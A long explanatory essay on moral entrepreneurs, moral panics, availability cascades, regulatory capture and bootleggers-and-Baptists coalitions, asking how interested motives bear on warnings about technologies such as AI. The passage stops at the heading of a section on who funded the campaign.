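# Moral entrepreneurship and interested motives in warnings about technology

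## What is a moral entrepreneur, and when is a warning interested?

Moral entrepreneurship means persuading a society to treat some conduct or thing as wrong and to make rules against it. The American sociologist Howard Becker called people who do this *moral entrepreneurs* in *Outsiders*, his 1963 book on deviance (behaviour that a group condemns as breaking its rules). Campaigners against alcohol and against slavery were moral entrepreneurs. People who warn that a new technology is dangerous often fit the description too, since many of them want a law, a standard or a ban.

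Sociologists and economists have long asked what moral entrepreneurs gain from their warnings. A successful warning can bring the person who gives it money, a bigger budget, influence, or a higher standing among colleagues, and it can hold a group together. A stake of this kind is an *interested motive* if the person benefits when the public believes in the danger, whether or not the danger exists. A *motive explanation* explains why people raise or deny a danger by what they gain from doing so. In the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI), those who warn of catastrophe and those who dismiss the warnings offer motive explanations of each other.

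### Becker's moral entrepreneur

Sociologists of the early 1960s mostly asked why some people break rules, and they looked for the answer in flawed personalities or frustrated ambitions. Becker asked where the rules come from. He wrote that deviance "is always the result of enterprise", meaning that before anyone can break a rule, somebody has to want it, campaign for it and get it adopted. His main example was the marijuana user. If he was right, a rule is weak evidence of how much harm the forbidden thing does, because a rule also needs someone to campaign for it, and some harmful things have no one campaigning against them.

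Becker described two types of moral entrepreneur. One is the *rule creator*, whose prototype is the "crusading reformer", as the legal scholar Pozen (2008) recounts in *We Are All Entrepreneurs Now*. This reformer is deeply disturbed by some evil that the existing rules do not address, and believes nothing will be right until new rules do. The crusader sees the evil as total and thinks any means of ending it is justified. Some crusaders stop once they have won. Others find they enjoy the work and move on to another cause, or return to complain that the gains of the last campaign have been lost.

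*Rule enforcers* administer rules that already exist. Becker's example was the police agencies that enforced Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. He describes enforcers as less naive and more pragmatic than crusaders. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015) starts from this contrast to examine the police officers who monitor cannabis cafés in Rotterdam. Pozen doubts that enforcers should be called entrepreneurs. Becker never explained what is enterprising about them, and later scholars who use the term almost always mean rule creators.

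Enforcers still matter to a question about motives because their jobs depend on the rule, whatever they think of the evil behind it. Looking back on his book four decades later, Becker (2005) wrote in *An Introduction to the Danish and Brazilian editions of Outsiders* that the people who staff police forces, courts and prisons "had their own interests and perspectives to protect". He added that the police very often adjusted crime figures to convince the public, insurers and politicians that they were doing a good job. That interest would tend to make crime look smaller, so people who make their living from a problem can sometimes gain by appearing to have it under control rather than by exaggerating it.

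Becker's crusader is deeply sincere. He thought many moral crusades had strong humanitarian overtones, and he counted the abolitionists as moral entrepreneurs along with the prohibitionists, whom he considered closer to meddling busybodies. On this view, crusaders are unreliable more because of their certainty than because of greed. Someone who believes any means are justified may overstate a danger while still believing in it.

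Later writers defined the idea differently. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who developed his own version in the late 1990s without citing Becker, defined moral entrepreneurs as people with "the power to change our moral intuitions". He argued that they do this by mixing appeals to self-interest with emotional appeals about who belongs to the community. His examples include Abraham Lincoln and Adolf Hitler, so he uses the term for good and bad causes alike. Political scientists who study a related figure, the policy entrepreneur, disagree about motive. Some reserve the label for people moved by more than narrow self-interest. John Kingdon, whose book on political agendas is the standard reference, included anyone seeking "material, purposive, or solidary benefits", meaning personal rewards such as money or office, the advance of a cause, or the pleasures of belonging.

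Pozen thinks that labels of this kind spread partly because they are vague. A speaker who calls an activist a moral entrepreneur can be confident that few listeners will ask for a justification. Some hear the label as an insult. One reviewer complained of "silly name-calling" because he or she thought Posner had applied it to moral philosophers. Posner had actually argued that they are especially unsuited to the role. Strictly, the label describes what a person is doing, not why they are doing it or whether the danger is real.

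### Moral panics and folk devils

Moral entrepreneurs also play a part in *moral panics*, the sociological term for periods of public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, about something portrayed as a danger to society's values. The standard study, *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (Cohen, 1972), examines the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth subcultures whose members scuffled at English seaside resorts between 1964 and 1966. A *folk devil* is the person, group or thing blamed in such a panic, as the Mods and Rockers were.

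*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) breaks Cohen's definition of a moral panic into a sequence of six steps. A condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities devise ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The perceived threat then disappears, sinks from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Cohen did not regard this order as inevitable.

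Cohen identified four sets of actors: the media, the moral entrepreneurs, the "control culture" of police, courts and politicians, and the public. The media mattered most to him. Early reports exaggerated who had done what at the seaside, predicted worse to come, and turned the words Mod and Rocker into symbols of menace. Cohen attributed this to ordinary newsmaking, not to a conspiracy among journalists. Newspapers have a commercial stake in alarming stories, but his explanation does not require any reporter to have written something they disbelieved.

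Calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or significance, not that nothing happened. Cohen made this point in the introduction he added to his book's third edition in 2002, explaining that the exaggeration may be relative to more reliable sources or to more serious problems. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009) largely agree in *Moral Panics*, and discuss scares about both unreal and real harms. They judge from the evidence that satanic ritual abuse, the subject of a scare about day-care centres, did not take place. They consider methamphetamine a harmful drug that was also the subject of a scare, with news reports of "instant addiction". A roughly true claim can still exaggerate the number of victims, the cost to society, the spread of the harm, or the certainty that a small harm will lead to a larger one.

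The first edition of their book, in 1994, listed five marks of a moral panic: heightened concern, hostility towards the supposed culprits, some consensus that the threat is serious, disproportion, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and subsides quickly. Disproportion is the most important of the five, and the one that critics of the concept attack most. Cohen thought that it could often be checked. If about 200 people a year make false claims for asylum, for example, then talk of a country "flooded" with bogus asylum seekers is out of proportion. There is no such count for a harm that has not yet happened, although Cohen held that projections can be scrutinised too.

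### Three models and the motives they imply

Who starts a moral panic, and why? Goode and Ben-Yehuda compared three answers, which Critcher summarises.

In the *grassroots* model, a panic grows out of anxieties that are already widespread, whether or not the threat is real. Campaigners, journalists and politicians voice a fear they did not create. They may benefit from doing so, but their motives do not explain why the fear exists.

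The *elite-engineered* model is nearly the opposite. A powerful group stirs up alarm about an issue it knows is exaggerated, to draw attention away from social problems it cannot or will not solve. The group is insincere by definition, so showing that the model fits a given case requires evidence of what the elite knew as well as what it gained. Evidence of gain is usually much easier to find.

A powerful group can also benefit from a panic without engineering it. In their 1978 study of the British alarm over mugging in 1972 and 1973, Stuart Hall and colleagues argued that the alarm helped to justify a wider law-and-order campaign. Critcher describes their mechanism as a closed circle in which reporters depended on official sources for news, put what those sources told them into popular language, and then presented the reaction back to officials as public opinion. A police chief could therefore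 honestly believe that the public was demanding what he had first proposed.

The *interest-group* model traces moral panics to what Goode and Ben-Yehuda call "the middle rungs of power and status", where professional associations, religious organisations, police forces and campaigning groups press the issue. The model allows for mixed motives, since members of such a group may fully believe the warning and also gain when a law, agency or profession is created to deal with the problem. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought that elites were marginal and that the most effective panics combine grassroots feeling with agitation from the middle.

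The American campaign over missing children in the 1980s, which Joel Best analysed in a 1990 book, had this combined form. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered a boy named Adam Walsh in Florida, and his parents became prominent activists. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year. Doctors, official agencies, grassroots organisations and activists from feminists to the New Right all took up the cause. Congress passed two laws, the second of which set up a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 1984. From 1985 journalists attacked the excessive claims, and attention declined. The Walshes' activism can be explained without any appeal to gain, which is a more plausible motive for an agency that might acquire new duties and staff. Since the parents and the agencies belonged to the same campaign, no single account of its motives would fit everyone involved.

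### Four meanings of "interested"

The same trouble arises with individuals, because calling a speaker interested can mean at least four things. To distinguish them, suppose that Ruth, a heating engineer, tells her town that a popular stove gives off dangerous fumes. She wants the council to require a yearly inspection of every stove.

Ruth may not believe her own warning. She has tested the stove and found nothing wrong, but she warns about it anyway because her firm carries out inspections and needs the work. This is deceit, and probably what most people take the accusation to mean. Under the elite-engineered model, elites deceive the public in the same way on a larger scale.

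Or Ruth may have come to believe it because it pays. When she began inspecting stoves, she had no strong opinion. She earned more when her customers were more worried, and over several years she got into the habit of treating each doubtful measurement as a bad one. She is now completely sincere, but she would have reached a different opinion if she had earned more by reassuring her customers.

In another version, Ruth has thought the stove dangerous since she was an apprentice, long before anyone paid her to say so. Most of the town's twenty engineers are unworried. A trade association that wants more inspections looks for a speaker, finds Ruth, and pays for her lecture tour. The local newspaper also prefers her, because a frightening engineer sells more copies than a calm one. Money has not changed Ruth's opinion, but it has affected which engineer the town hears, and residents who assume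 she is typical of her trade will be mistaken about the other nineteen.

Finally, Ruth may believe the warning and earn nothing from it, while someone else profits. In this version, she has no inspection business and gives her talks for free, but a company that makes electric stoves quietly lobbies for her proposal because it expects to sell more stoves if the council acts. The company has an interested motive and Ruth does not, so a critic who correctly says that "there is money behind the campaign" would be wrong to conclude that Ruth is campaigning for money.

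Real cases blend these. A funder may select a speaker for a belief the speaker already holds, and after some years on a salary the speaker may find that belief harder to give up. Selection has then turned into something like the second version. But the four require different evidence and deserve different amounts of blame, and only deceit makes Ruth a liar.

### Sincerity, gain and truth

People arguing about interested warnings tend to confuse three questions: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker gains from the warning, and whether the warning is true. Sincerity concerns the speaker's state of mind, and gain concerns the speaker's income, career and friendships. To find out whether the warning is true, somebody has to test the technology.

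Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The deceitful Ruth could be right by accident, if her instrument was faulty and the stove does give off fumes, and the Ruth who gives free talks could be entirely wrong. Becker's own examples suggest that fervour is weak evidence of a cause's merit. He described abolitionists and prohibitionists as the same type of person, but very few people now think their causes were equally good.

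The outcome does not always settle whether a warning was true, either. Goode and Ben-Yehuda mention the fear, shortly before the year 2000, that computers not programmed for the new date would stop working. They note that the problems that followed were minor and scattered. One would expect this result if the fear was baseless, but also if programmers had heeded the warning and repaired the important systems in time.

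All three questions also apply to people who say there is no danger. Cohen came to think that sociologists should expose under-reaction as well as over-reaction. He wanted to encourage something like a moral panic about mass atrocities, which he thought the public ignored. He distinguished three forms of denial: that nothing happened, that something happened but it is not what it looks like, and that what happened was not really bad. Ruth's opponents could use any of them. The stove's manufacturer has an obvious stake in the stove being considered safe, but may sincerely believe it is safe and may be correct.

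Becker wrote in 2005 that if he could revise *Outsiders*, he would give great weight to the Brazilian anthropologist Gilberto Velho's suggestion to treat deviance as a process of accusation. One then asks who accuses whom, of what, and in what circumstances other people accept the accusation. Ruth accuses the manufacturer of selling a dangerous stove. The manufacturer may answer that she only wants the inspection fees. That is also an accusation, and the council might accept it without anybody having tested the stove.

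## How does a shared danger bind a group and raise its standing?

A person can gain from a warning without making money from it. If Ruth gives her talks about the stove for free and the town comes to agree with her, people will respect her as the engineer who saw the danger first. The neighbours who handed out her leaflets may have made friends they don't want to lose. Sociologists and economists have used such gains in prestige and fellowship to explain why whole movements take up one danger and ignore another.

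### Temperance and prestige

The American sociologist Joseph Gusfield wrote the classic study of this kind, *Symbolic Crusade* (1963), about the temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol and eventually won Prohibition. In his reading, abstinence stood for the way of life of old Protestant families who thought of the country as theirs, and drinking for that of newer, largely Catholic immigrants, so the fight over alcohol was also about whose customs counted as respectable.

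Gusfield, in the book excerpt *Class Politics and Status Politics*, separates conflicts over material resources from conflicts over prestige, the approval and deference a group can command. A trade union that wins a minimum wage gets higher pay, while a temperance society that wins a ban on alcohol gets respect, because the law publicly marks its members' habits as right and drinkers' habits as wrong. The supporters have much of what they wanted as soon as the law passes, even if hardly anyone obeys it. Gusfield called such goals symbolic and wrote that a legislative victory, "whatever its factual consequences, confers respect and approval on its supporters".

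Gusfield (1955) found some evidence that the temperance movement's message followed its social position. For *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, he examined the journals and reports of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and interviewed its leaders. Before Prohibition, the union mostly presented temperance as a remedy for the troubles of the poor. After repeal, it turned to moral indignation at the way the upper middle class lived. Between 1885 and 1950, its local leaders also came increasingly from lower down the social scale. Alcohol itself had not changed, but the drinkers the union criticized now ranked above its members socially rather than below them.

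Campaigners against alcohol did have something to worry about, though. Aaron and Musto (1981), in a history of temperance for the US National Research Council, credit Gusfield with explaining the movement where earlier writers had ridiculed it. They also complain that his approach drew attention away from what the campaigners wanted done about drink. By the most conservative estimate they cite, American consumption of hard liquor rose from 2.5 gallons per head in 1792 to almost 5 in 1810. The people who organised against drinking in the following decades could have been both defending their prestige and responding to a real change.

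Later researchers looked for status discontent in campaigns against pornography, with mixed results. Zurcher and Kirkpatrick interviewed people at the centre of two campaigns and concluded that they were dissatisfied with their status and had mobilised to protect the prestige of a traditional way of life. Wood and Hughes (1984), in *The Moral Basis of Moral Reform*, used national opinion surveys from 1973 to 1980 to test whether people in positions that ought to produce status discontent, such as migrants from the countryside or the self-employed, were more likely to support the cause. These positions made no difference after controlling for religion, education, residence, age and sex. People who had grown up among those who disapproved of pornography tended to disapprove of it too, and status discontent was not needed to explain this. Status might still matter for the campaigns' organisers,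 whom Zurcher and Kirkpatrick interviewed, because the surveys measured only support for the cause.

Wendell and Tatalovich (2023), who would like to revive the approach, write in *Status politics is the origin of morality policy* that sociologists have since largely given it up. Several critics concluded that people in these movements were defending values they cherished and cared much less about prestige. These motives are hard for an observer to tell apart. In *Moral regulation as status politics*, Ruonavaara (2022) lists proving status anxiety among the theory's unsolved problems, along with its reliance on observers' explanations of other people's conduct. A temperance campaigner would probably have denied being anxious about her status, and Gusfield's theory would predict that denial.

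### Why a group of volunteers might need a danger

Gusfield's Protestants shared a way of life before they began their campaign, but many protest groups start with much less in common. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the British anthropologist Mary Douglas and the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky presented a theory of how such groups choose their causes.

In *Risk and Culture*, Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky start from the fact that nobody can worry about everything. They describe a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but worried especially about barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. Americans in the 1970s were living longer than their grandparents, yet had become much more afraid of pollution. Douglas had argued since the 1960s that societies tend to pick out dangers that allow them to blame somebody. The book gives the example of fourteenth-century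 Europe, where dirty water was a constant hazard but became a public issue when persecutors accused Jews of poisoning the wells.

The theory then explains the danger a group fears by how the group is organised. Douglas and Wildavsky divided American society into a "center", made up of big government and big business, and a "border" of small voluntary groups that distrust both. A border group has no salaries or ranks, so it cannot dock a member's pay or offer a promotion. Because no one starts with authority over the others, the members usually adopt equality as a principle, which slows decisions and leaves nobody to end a quarrel. Since members can also leave at any time, the group is always in danger of breaking up.

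An outside threat helps to hold a group together. If the world beyond the group is corrupt and is poisoning everyone, a member who leaves is joining the polluters. Some threats do this better than others. An invisible danger is hard for a doubtful member to check and dismiss. If the damage is permanent, nobody can suggest waiting to find out. And if greed at the center of society is causing it, the blame falls entirely on outsiders. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote that members need to agree on an image of cosmic evil, and that "the idea of global, irreversible damage serves well" for this. They called these groups sects and thought that the threat of nature punishing the wicked did for them what the threat of God's punishment does for a religious sect.

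Douglas and Wildavsky concluded that voluntary groups of equals will select dangers of this type. Their claim is about which dangers groups emphasize, and those dangers may be real, as Tansey and O'Riordan (1999) point out in their review of the theory, *Cultural theory and risk*. No one in the group has to plan this selection. If a hundred groups form around a hundred causes, and those with dull or fixable causes lose their members, most of the groups left after ten years will be ones that fear something vast and irreversible. Their founders may have chosen these causes without considering how they would affect recruitment.

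The book's best illustration is a split in the Sierra Club, an old American conservation society known for its hikes. The club expanded fast under an energetic leader, David Brower, and long-standing members feared that growth would destroy its character. They won a vote, and Brower left and founded Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian. The Sierra Club, with its paid staff and settled hierarchy, went on protecting wilderness, while Friends of the Earth fought pollution and the industrial system that produced it. Douglas and Wildavsky thought the contrast showed that a group's organisation shapes its fears, because a hierarchy worries mostly about changes to its own structure and a sect worries about contamination from outside.

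The comparison is suggestive because both groups drew on the same kind of people in the same years. But the causation could run the other way. Members who were already most alarmed about industry had the most reason to follow Brower out, and people who distrust large institutions may prefer to join a group without ranks.

### Objections to *Risk and Culture*

The philosopher Ian Hacking reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in September 1982. He admired it, but found the theory "scanty and ill-tested" and thought the book came close to treating every perceived danger as a product of culture. The cattle-herding Hima of Uganda believe that a person who eats vegetables and then drinks milk will make the cows ill, though the cows are in fact safe. Most industrial pollutants do make people uncomfortable or ill, and the book did not emphasize this difference. Douglas had taught for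 years in London, not far from an island in the Thames where a plant processed liquefied gas. A 1978 British government report had put the yearly chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand. Hacking asked whether sociology was needed to explain why people were scared of such dangers.

Hacking also objected to the book's ending, which admits a "bias towards the center" and calls for resilient central institutions. He could not see how this followed, because if new technologies keep producing unforeseen hazards, one could as easily conclude that society needs more border groups to notice them.

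Critics suspected that the authors had explained away only the views of people they disliked, and Wildavsky gave them grounds for this. His article *Pollution as Moral Coercion* (1982), published in the journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, attributed the charge of widespread pollution to the "internal needs" of sectarian groups and called it an attack on libertarian culture. *Blaming Victims* (1985), a review essay, applied the method to its inventors and suggested that their wish to play down risk might reflect the good fortune of upper-middle-class professionals.

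The theory itself is more even-handed than this use of it. It implies that people who value order will fear crime and foreign enemies, and that people who value markets will fear whatever threatens free exchange. Wildavsky noted that those most worried about attack from abroad tend to worry less about pollution at home, and that each side picks dangers that fit the way of life it prefers. Douglas later regretted the phrase "social construction" of risk, because readers took it to deny that risks were real, and suggested "construal" instead. Her clarification is reasonable, but if every group, including those that turn out to be right, selects its dangers to suit itself, the theory cannot be used to tell sound fears from unsound ones.

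Survey tests of the theory produced weak results. Douglas had sorted social settings into four types (hierarchical, egalitarian, individualist and fatalist) by how tightly a group binds its members and how far rules govern their behaviour. Researchers turned each type into a set of statements, asked people how far they agreed, and compared the answers with the same people's ratings of how dangerous various risks were. Tansey and O'Riordan report that the highest correlation in one such study, by Claire Marris and colleagues in 1998, was 0.34. A correlation of that size accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. Only 14 per cent of the sample fitted clearly into one of the four types.

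Defenders of the theory answered that surveys of individuals were the wrong test. The anthropologist Steve Rayner argued that the theory predicts what people will say in a given setting, and that individuals "may flit like butterflies from context to context". Someone can talk like an egalitarian at a protest meeting and like a trader at work. This fits the original book, which was about organisations, but it leaves the theory with little systematic evidence. Rayner and a colleague had proposed measuring groups directly, for instance by how often members met and how much of their time they spent together, but conceded that this would be extremely hard.

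### How doubters come to endorse a risk

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a mechanism for how a fear passes from one person to the next, which neither theory describes. They called it an *availability cascade*, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a cascade, people who hear a danger mentioned more often find it more plausible and mention it more often themselves.

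Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, distinguish two motives for going along with an alarm. The informational motive is the wish to be right. Someone who knows little about a waste dump hears three friends call it dangerous and assumes they cannot all be mistaken. The reputational motive is the wish to be liked, or at least left alone. Someone who doubts the danger says nothing, or agrees aloud, to avoid seeming stupid or callous. The two motives reinforce each other because the next listener cannot tell which speakers are sincere.

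In an invented example, ten residents of Ruth's town are deciding whether to sign a petition that calls the stove dangerous. Two of them believe it. The other eight doubt it, and each dislikes signing something she doubts. That dislike is scored from 3 for the mildest doubter to 10 for the firmest, with one doubter at each number. Every signature already on the petition adds some social pressure, and a doubter signs when the pressure at least equals her dislike.

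Suppose each signature adds one point of pressure to sign. The two believers sign, which adds 2 points. The mildest doubter needs 3, so the petition stops at two names. Then the believers begin to say that anyone who will not sign must not care about the town's children, and each signature now adds two points. Two names now make 4 points, so the doubters who need 3 and 4 sign. Four names make 8, which is enough for the next four people. Eight names make 16, and the last two sign. All ten people have now signed, but eight of them still doubt what the petition says.

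A newcomer arrives who knows nothing about stoves. He thinks the stove is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and that each resident, judging independently, would be right two times in three. Each signature should then double the odds that the stove is dangerous, and each refusal should halve them. Ten signatures give odds of 1,024 to 1 that it is dangerous, so he signs too, sincerely and under no pressure. If everyone had been candid, he would have seen two signatures and eight refusals, which give odds of 64 to 1 that the stove is safe.

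A shrewder newcomer would guess that some of the people named were insincere. Kuran and Sunstein think people do allow for this, but usually not enough. They add that as open doubters become rarer, those who remain begin to wonder whether they have missed something obvious. Doubts that people were once afraid to voice can eventually disappear.

A consensus built like this can also collapse quickly. In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match a line to one of three others by length, after several of his assistants had given the same wrong answer aloud. His real subjects answered wrongly about a third of the time, although the task was easy. When one assistant gave the right answer, the errors fell sharply. In the petition, the doubter at 3 would be the best person to speak up early, because her name is one of the first two after the believers' names.

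Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start cascades *availability entrepreneurs*. These people closely resemble Becker's crusaders, and Kuran and Sunstein think many, perhaps most, of them more or less believe what they say. An activist against nuclear power, for example, may be certain of the danger because all her friends are. The main cases in the article are scares that Kuran and Sunstein considered exaggerated, including those over chemical waste at Love Canal in New York State and over Alar, a chemical used on apples. But they also credit these campaigners with vital services. If people who complain about other people's smoke are seen as fussy, thousands may put up with it in silence until somebody organises the complaint.

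The social pressure in the petition example can just as easily produce reassurance. If two of the ten people firmly believe the stove is safe, the other eight privately worry, and worriers are mocked as hysterical, all ten will declare it safe. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of global warming. If people who call it grave are treated as fanatics, others who agree will keep quiet, and a serious problem will go without a response.

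### What moral framing adds to the price of doubt

The remark about the children changed the outcome of the petition, though it contained no new information about stoves. It was an example of *in-group moral framing*, which means describing a danger so that members of one's own group appear responsible and outsiders appear reckless or blind. Kuran and Sunstein compare approval to a subsidy for those who agree and disapproval to a tax on those who do not. Moral framing raises that tax because it makes doubt about a fact count as evidence of bad character.

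A person who doubts the majority view has to justify her position at length, while those who agree don't have to explain themselves, so she may decide that arguing is not worth the time. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern about it, in case the public later decides that it was serious and remembers her as "weak on the environment". Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance.

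Framing also protects the group from evidence. If a spokesman for the chemical industry publishes data showing that a dump is safe, most listeners will discount the data because of his employer, and some will see them as a sign of a cover-up. Such distrust is often sensible, but a group that explains every objection by the objector's motives never has to examine the objections themselves. Scorn from outside may even help, since a member ridiculed by the public can gain respect or a position of leadership within the group.

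Moralising a danger also makes compromise harder. Two sides that disagree about how much to spend on filters can agree on a figure in between, but it is difficult to find a middle ground between virtue and sin. Gusfield made this point about temperance, in a passage that Wendell and Tatalovich quote. Their own explanation draws on research into disgust, which keeps people away from contaminated food but which people also feel towards groups whose habits offend them. They cite a study across three generations in which disgust best explained why people considered smoking immoral. Smoking does kill people, so a danger can be both heavily moralised and well established.

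Environmentalists and their opponents were both using such frames by the early 1980s. In his review, Hacking mentions a letter from the Nature Conservancy, an American conservation charity, that cast outsiders as wicked. It began by asking readers whether they wanted "to make a deal with the devil". He also mentions two analysts at a research institute funded by electricity companies, who described environmentalists as part of a "conflict industry", that is, as troublemakers with something to gain.

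### Does condemnation win status?

All these accounts assume that people think better of someone who denounces a wrong. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* (2016), with games played for real money. One player, the observer, saw another behave selfishly towards a third and could pay to have the selfish player fined. A fourth player learned what the observer had decided, then chose how much money to entrust to the observer, who was free to keep it.

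Players entrusted more to observers who had punished, and those observers did return more. Punishing worked as a *costly signal*, an act that is credible because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. When observers could also spend money on helping the victim, the other players learned less about them from punishment and more from helping. So condemnation can bring a reward and still be honest evidence of good character. However, the players all knew that the selfish player had been selfish, whereas people in a dispute over a new technology disagree about whether anyone has done wrong. Condemning someone in words also usually costs much less than paying to punish them.

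Philosophers call moral talk *moral grandstanding* when the speaker uses it to gain status. Joshua Grubbs and colleagues tried to measure this motive in *Moral Grandstanding in Public Discourse* (2019). In six questionnaire studies in the United States, with samples ranging from 356 students to 2,519 adults, they asked people whether they shared their moral and political beliefs to win admiration or to put opponents down. People who reported doing this more also scored higher on status-seeking traits and reported more moral and political conflict in their lives. These correlations between self-reports suggest that some people moralise for status, but they don't show that it works, and they can't identify the motive behind any particular warning.

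There is better evidence that approval encourages outrage. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. Users who received more likes and shares when they expressed outrage were more likely to express it again. Two experiments in which the researchers controlled the feedback, with 240 participants in total, had similar results. But users in politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, responded less to likes and shares. They seemed to be following the group's norms, so a person may keep denouncing outsiders long after others stop approving.

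## How can a warning bring money, budgets or protection from rivals?

A successful warning can also bring financial gains. If the council in Ruth's town decides that the stove is dangerous, her firm may earn inspection fees, the council's safety department may get more staff, and the company that makes electric stoves may lose a competitor. Economists have studied the last of these gains most, because it helps explain why businesses sometimes ask governments to regulate them.

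### Stigler and regulatory capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, and that officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey.

Stigler began with the government's power to compel people, which no company has. An industry can use this power to obtain a subsidy, keep out new competitors, weaken substitute products (butter producers wanted the government to suppress margarine), or fix prices. Keeping out competitors is often worth more than a subsidy. When Stigler wrote, American limits on oil imports were costing consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He explained that existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every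 new company that entered the business.

He tested the theory on the weight limits that every American state had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks were taking freight from the railways, mainly on short journeys. If the railways influenced the limits, states where the average rail journey was short should have had the strictest ones, and they did. For each additional 100 miles of average rail journey, the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher. States with more trucks on farms and states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks. Texas and Louisiana protected the railways almost openly, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

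This is stronger evidence than the railways' gains alone, because Stigler's theory predicted which states would have strict rules. But other explanations are possible. States with long rail journeys tend to be large and thinly populated, and people there may have needed heavier trucks for reasons unrelated to the railways. The link with good roads also suggests that some legislators wanted to protect their highways from damage, which is a public purpose.

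Economists speak of *regulatory capture* when regulation is bent to serve the regulated industry or some firms in it. They usually trace the idea to an article by Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. An admiring anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, the first being that Stigler overclaims. His colleague Sam Peltzman, who developed the theory further, now defends a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition.

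### Why a large company may want a costly rule

Peltzman's examples are medicines and banks. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first prove to the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. Large companies can afford this expense much more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, imposed costs that led many smaller banks to leave the business.

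Suppose a safety rule costs every company in an industry $20 million a year for testing, paperwork and lawyers. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 80 per cent for one with $25 million, which will almost certainly close or sell itself to a larger company.

The large company is still $20 million poorer, so it gains overall only if it wins enough business from the companies that close. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs $100 million in new sales to break even, which is the combined revenue of four of the small companies. It may also value the rule for discouraging new competitors.

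Now suppose that legislators exempt every company with less than $500 million in revenue. The small company then pays nothing, while the large company pays $20 million a year for a rule that removes none of its small competitors. On these figures, the large company would be better off with no rule.

A law that exempts smaller companies might still give a large company some protection from mid-sized rivals. A rival that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue crosses the threshold and takes on a yearly cost of $20 million, as much as it added in sales. Its owners may decide not to grow. The large company would get no relative advantage from a cost that rose in proportion to revenue, since every company would pay the same percentage. Critics who say that AI companies support regulation to burden smaller rivals are relying on this arithmetic, so their case depends on the costs and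 thresholds in the particular law.

Politics may shift those thresholds in favour of small companies. Stigler noticed that these companies tend to have more influence over legislators than their market share would suggest. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 per cent.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

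A politician can hardly tell voters that a rule is meant to protect the largest company in an industry. Stigler thought that an informed public would reject the oil quotas in a direct vote, and that they survived partly because people can rarely vote on a single issue. But some rules that protect companies are popular. The economist Bruce Yandle proposed an explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983).

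In 1976 Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He had collected examples of rules that cost a great deal and achieved little, and he assumed that the regulators needed to learn some economics. Many of them already knew it. He was even more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and sometimes feared he would abolish them.

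He named his theory after the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, especially on the Sabbath. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for one day a week. In a *bootleggers and Baptists* coalition, some people support a rule out of conviction and others because they profit from it.

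Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that each group contributes something the other lacks. The Baptists make a public moral case for the law, so a politician can vote for it without seeming to serve anybody's profits. They also monitor whether the authorities enforce it. The bootleggers give money, usually privately, and care more about the law's details than its principle. A bootlegger would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because he wants less competition without losing customers.

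The coalition works best if the Baptists are sincere. A bootlegger could pay an actor to preach against drink, but voters who found out would ignore the sermon, and the actor would stop reporting open bars once the payments stopped. Sincere Baptists campaign without pay and are hard to discredit. They don't need to meet a bootlegger or know that any support them. Ruth is in the same position when she gives free talks while an electric-stove company quietly lobbies for her proposal.

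The moral side only has to seem sincere to voters. Yandle describes companies that tried to do without Baptists by making the moral argument themselves. In 1998, members of Congress from oil-producing regions were attacking a federal subsidy of 5.4 cents a gallon for ethanol, a fuel made from corn. The National Corn Growers Association began to promote ethanol as a remedy for global warming, senior officials took up the argument, and the subsidy survived.

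### Who paid for the campaign?

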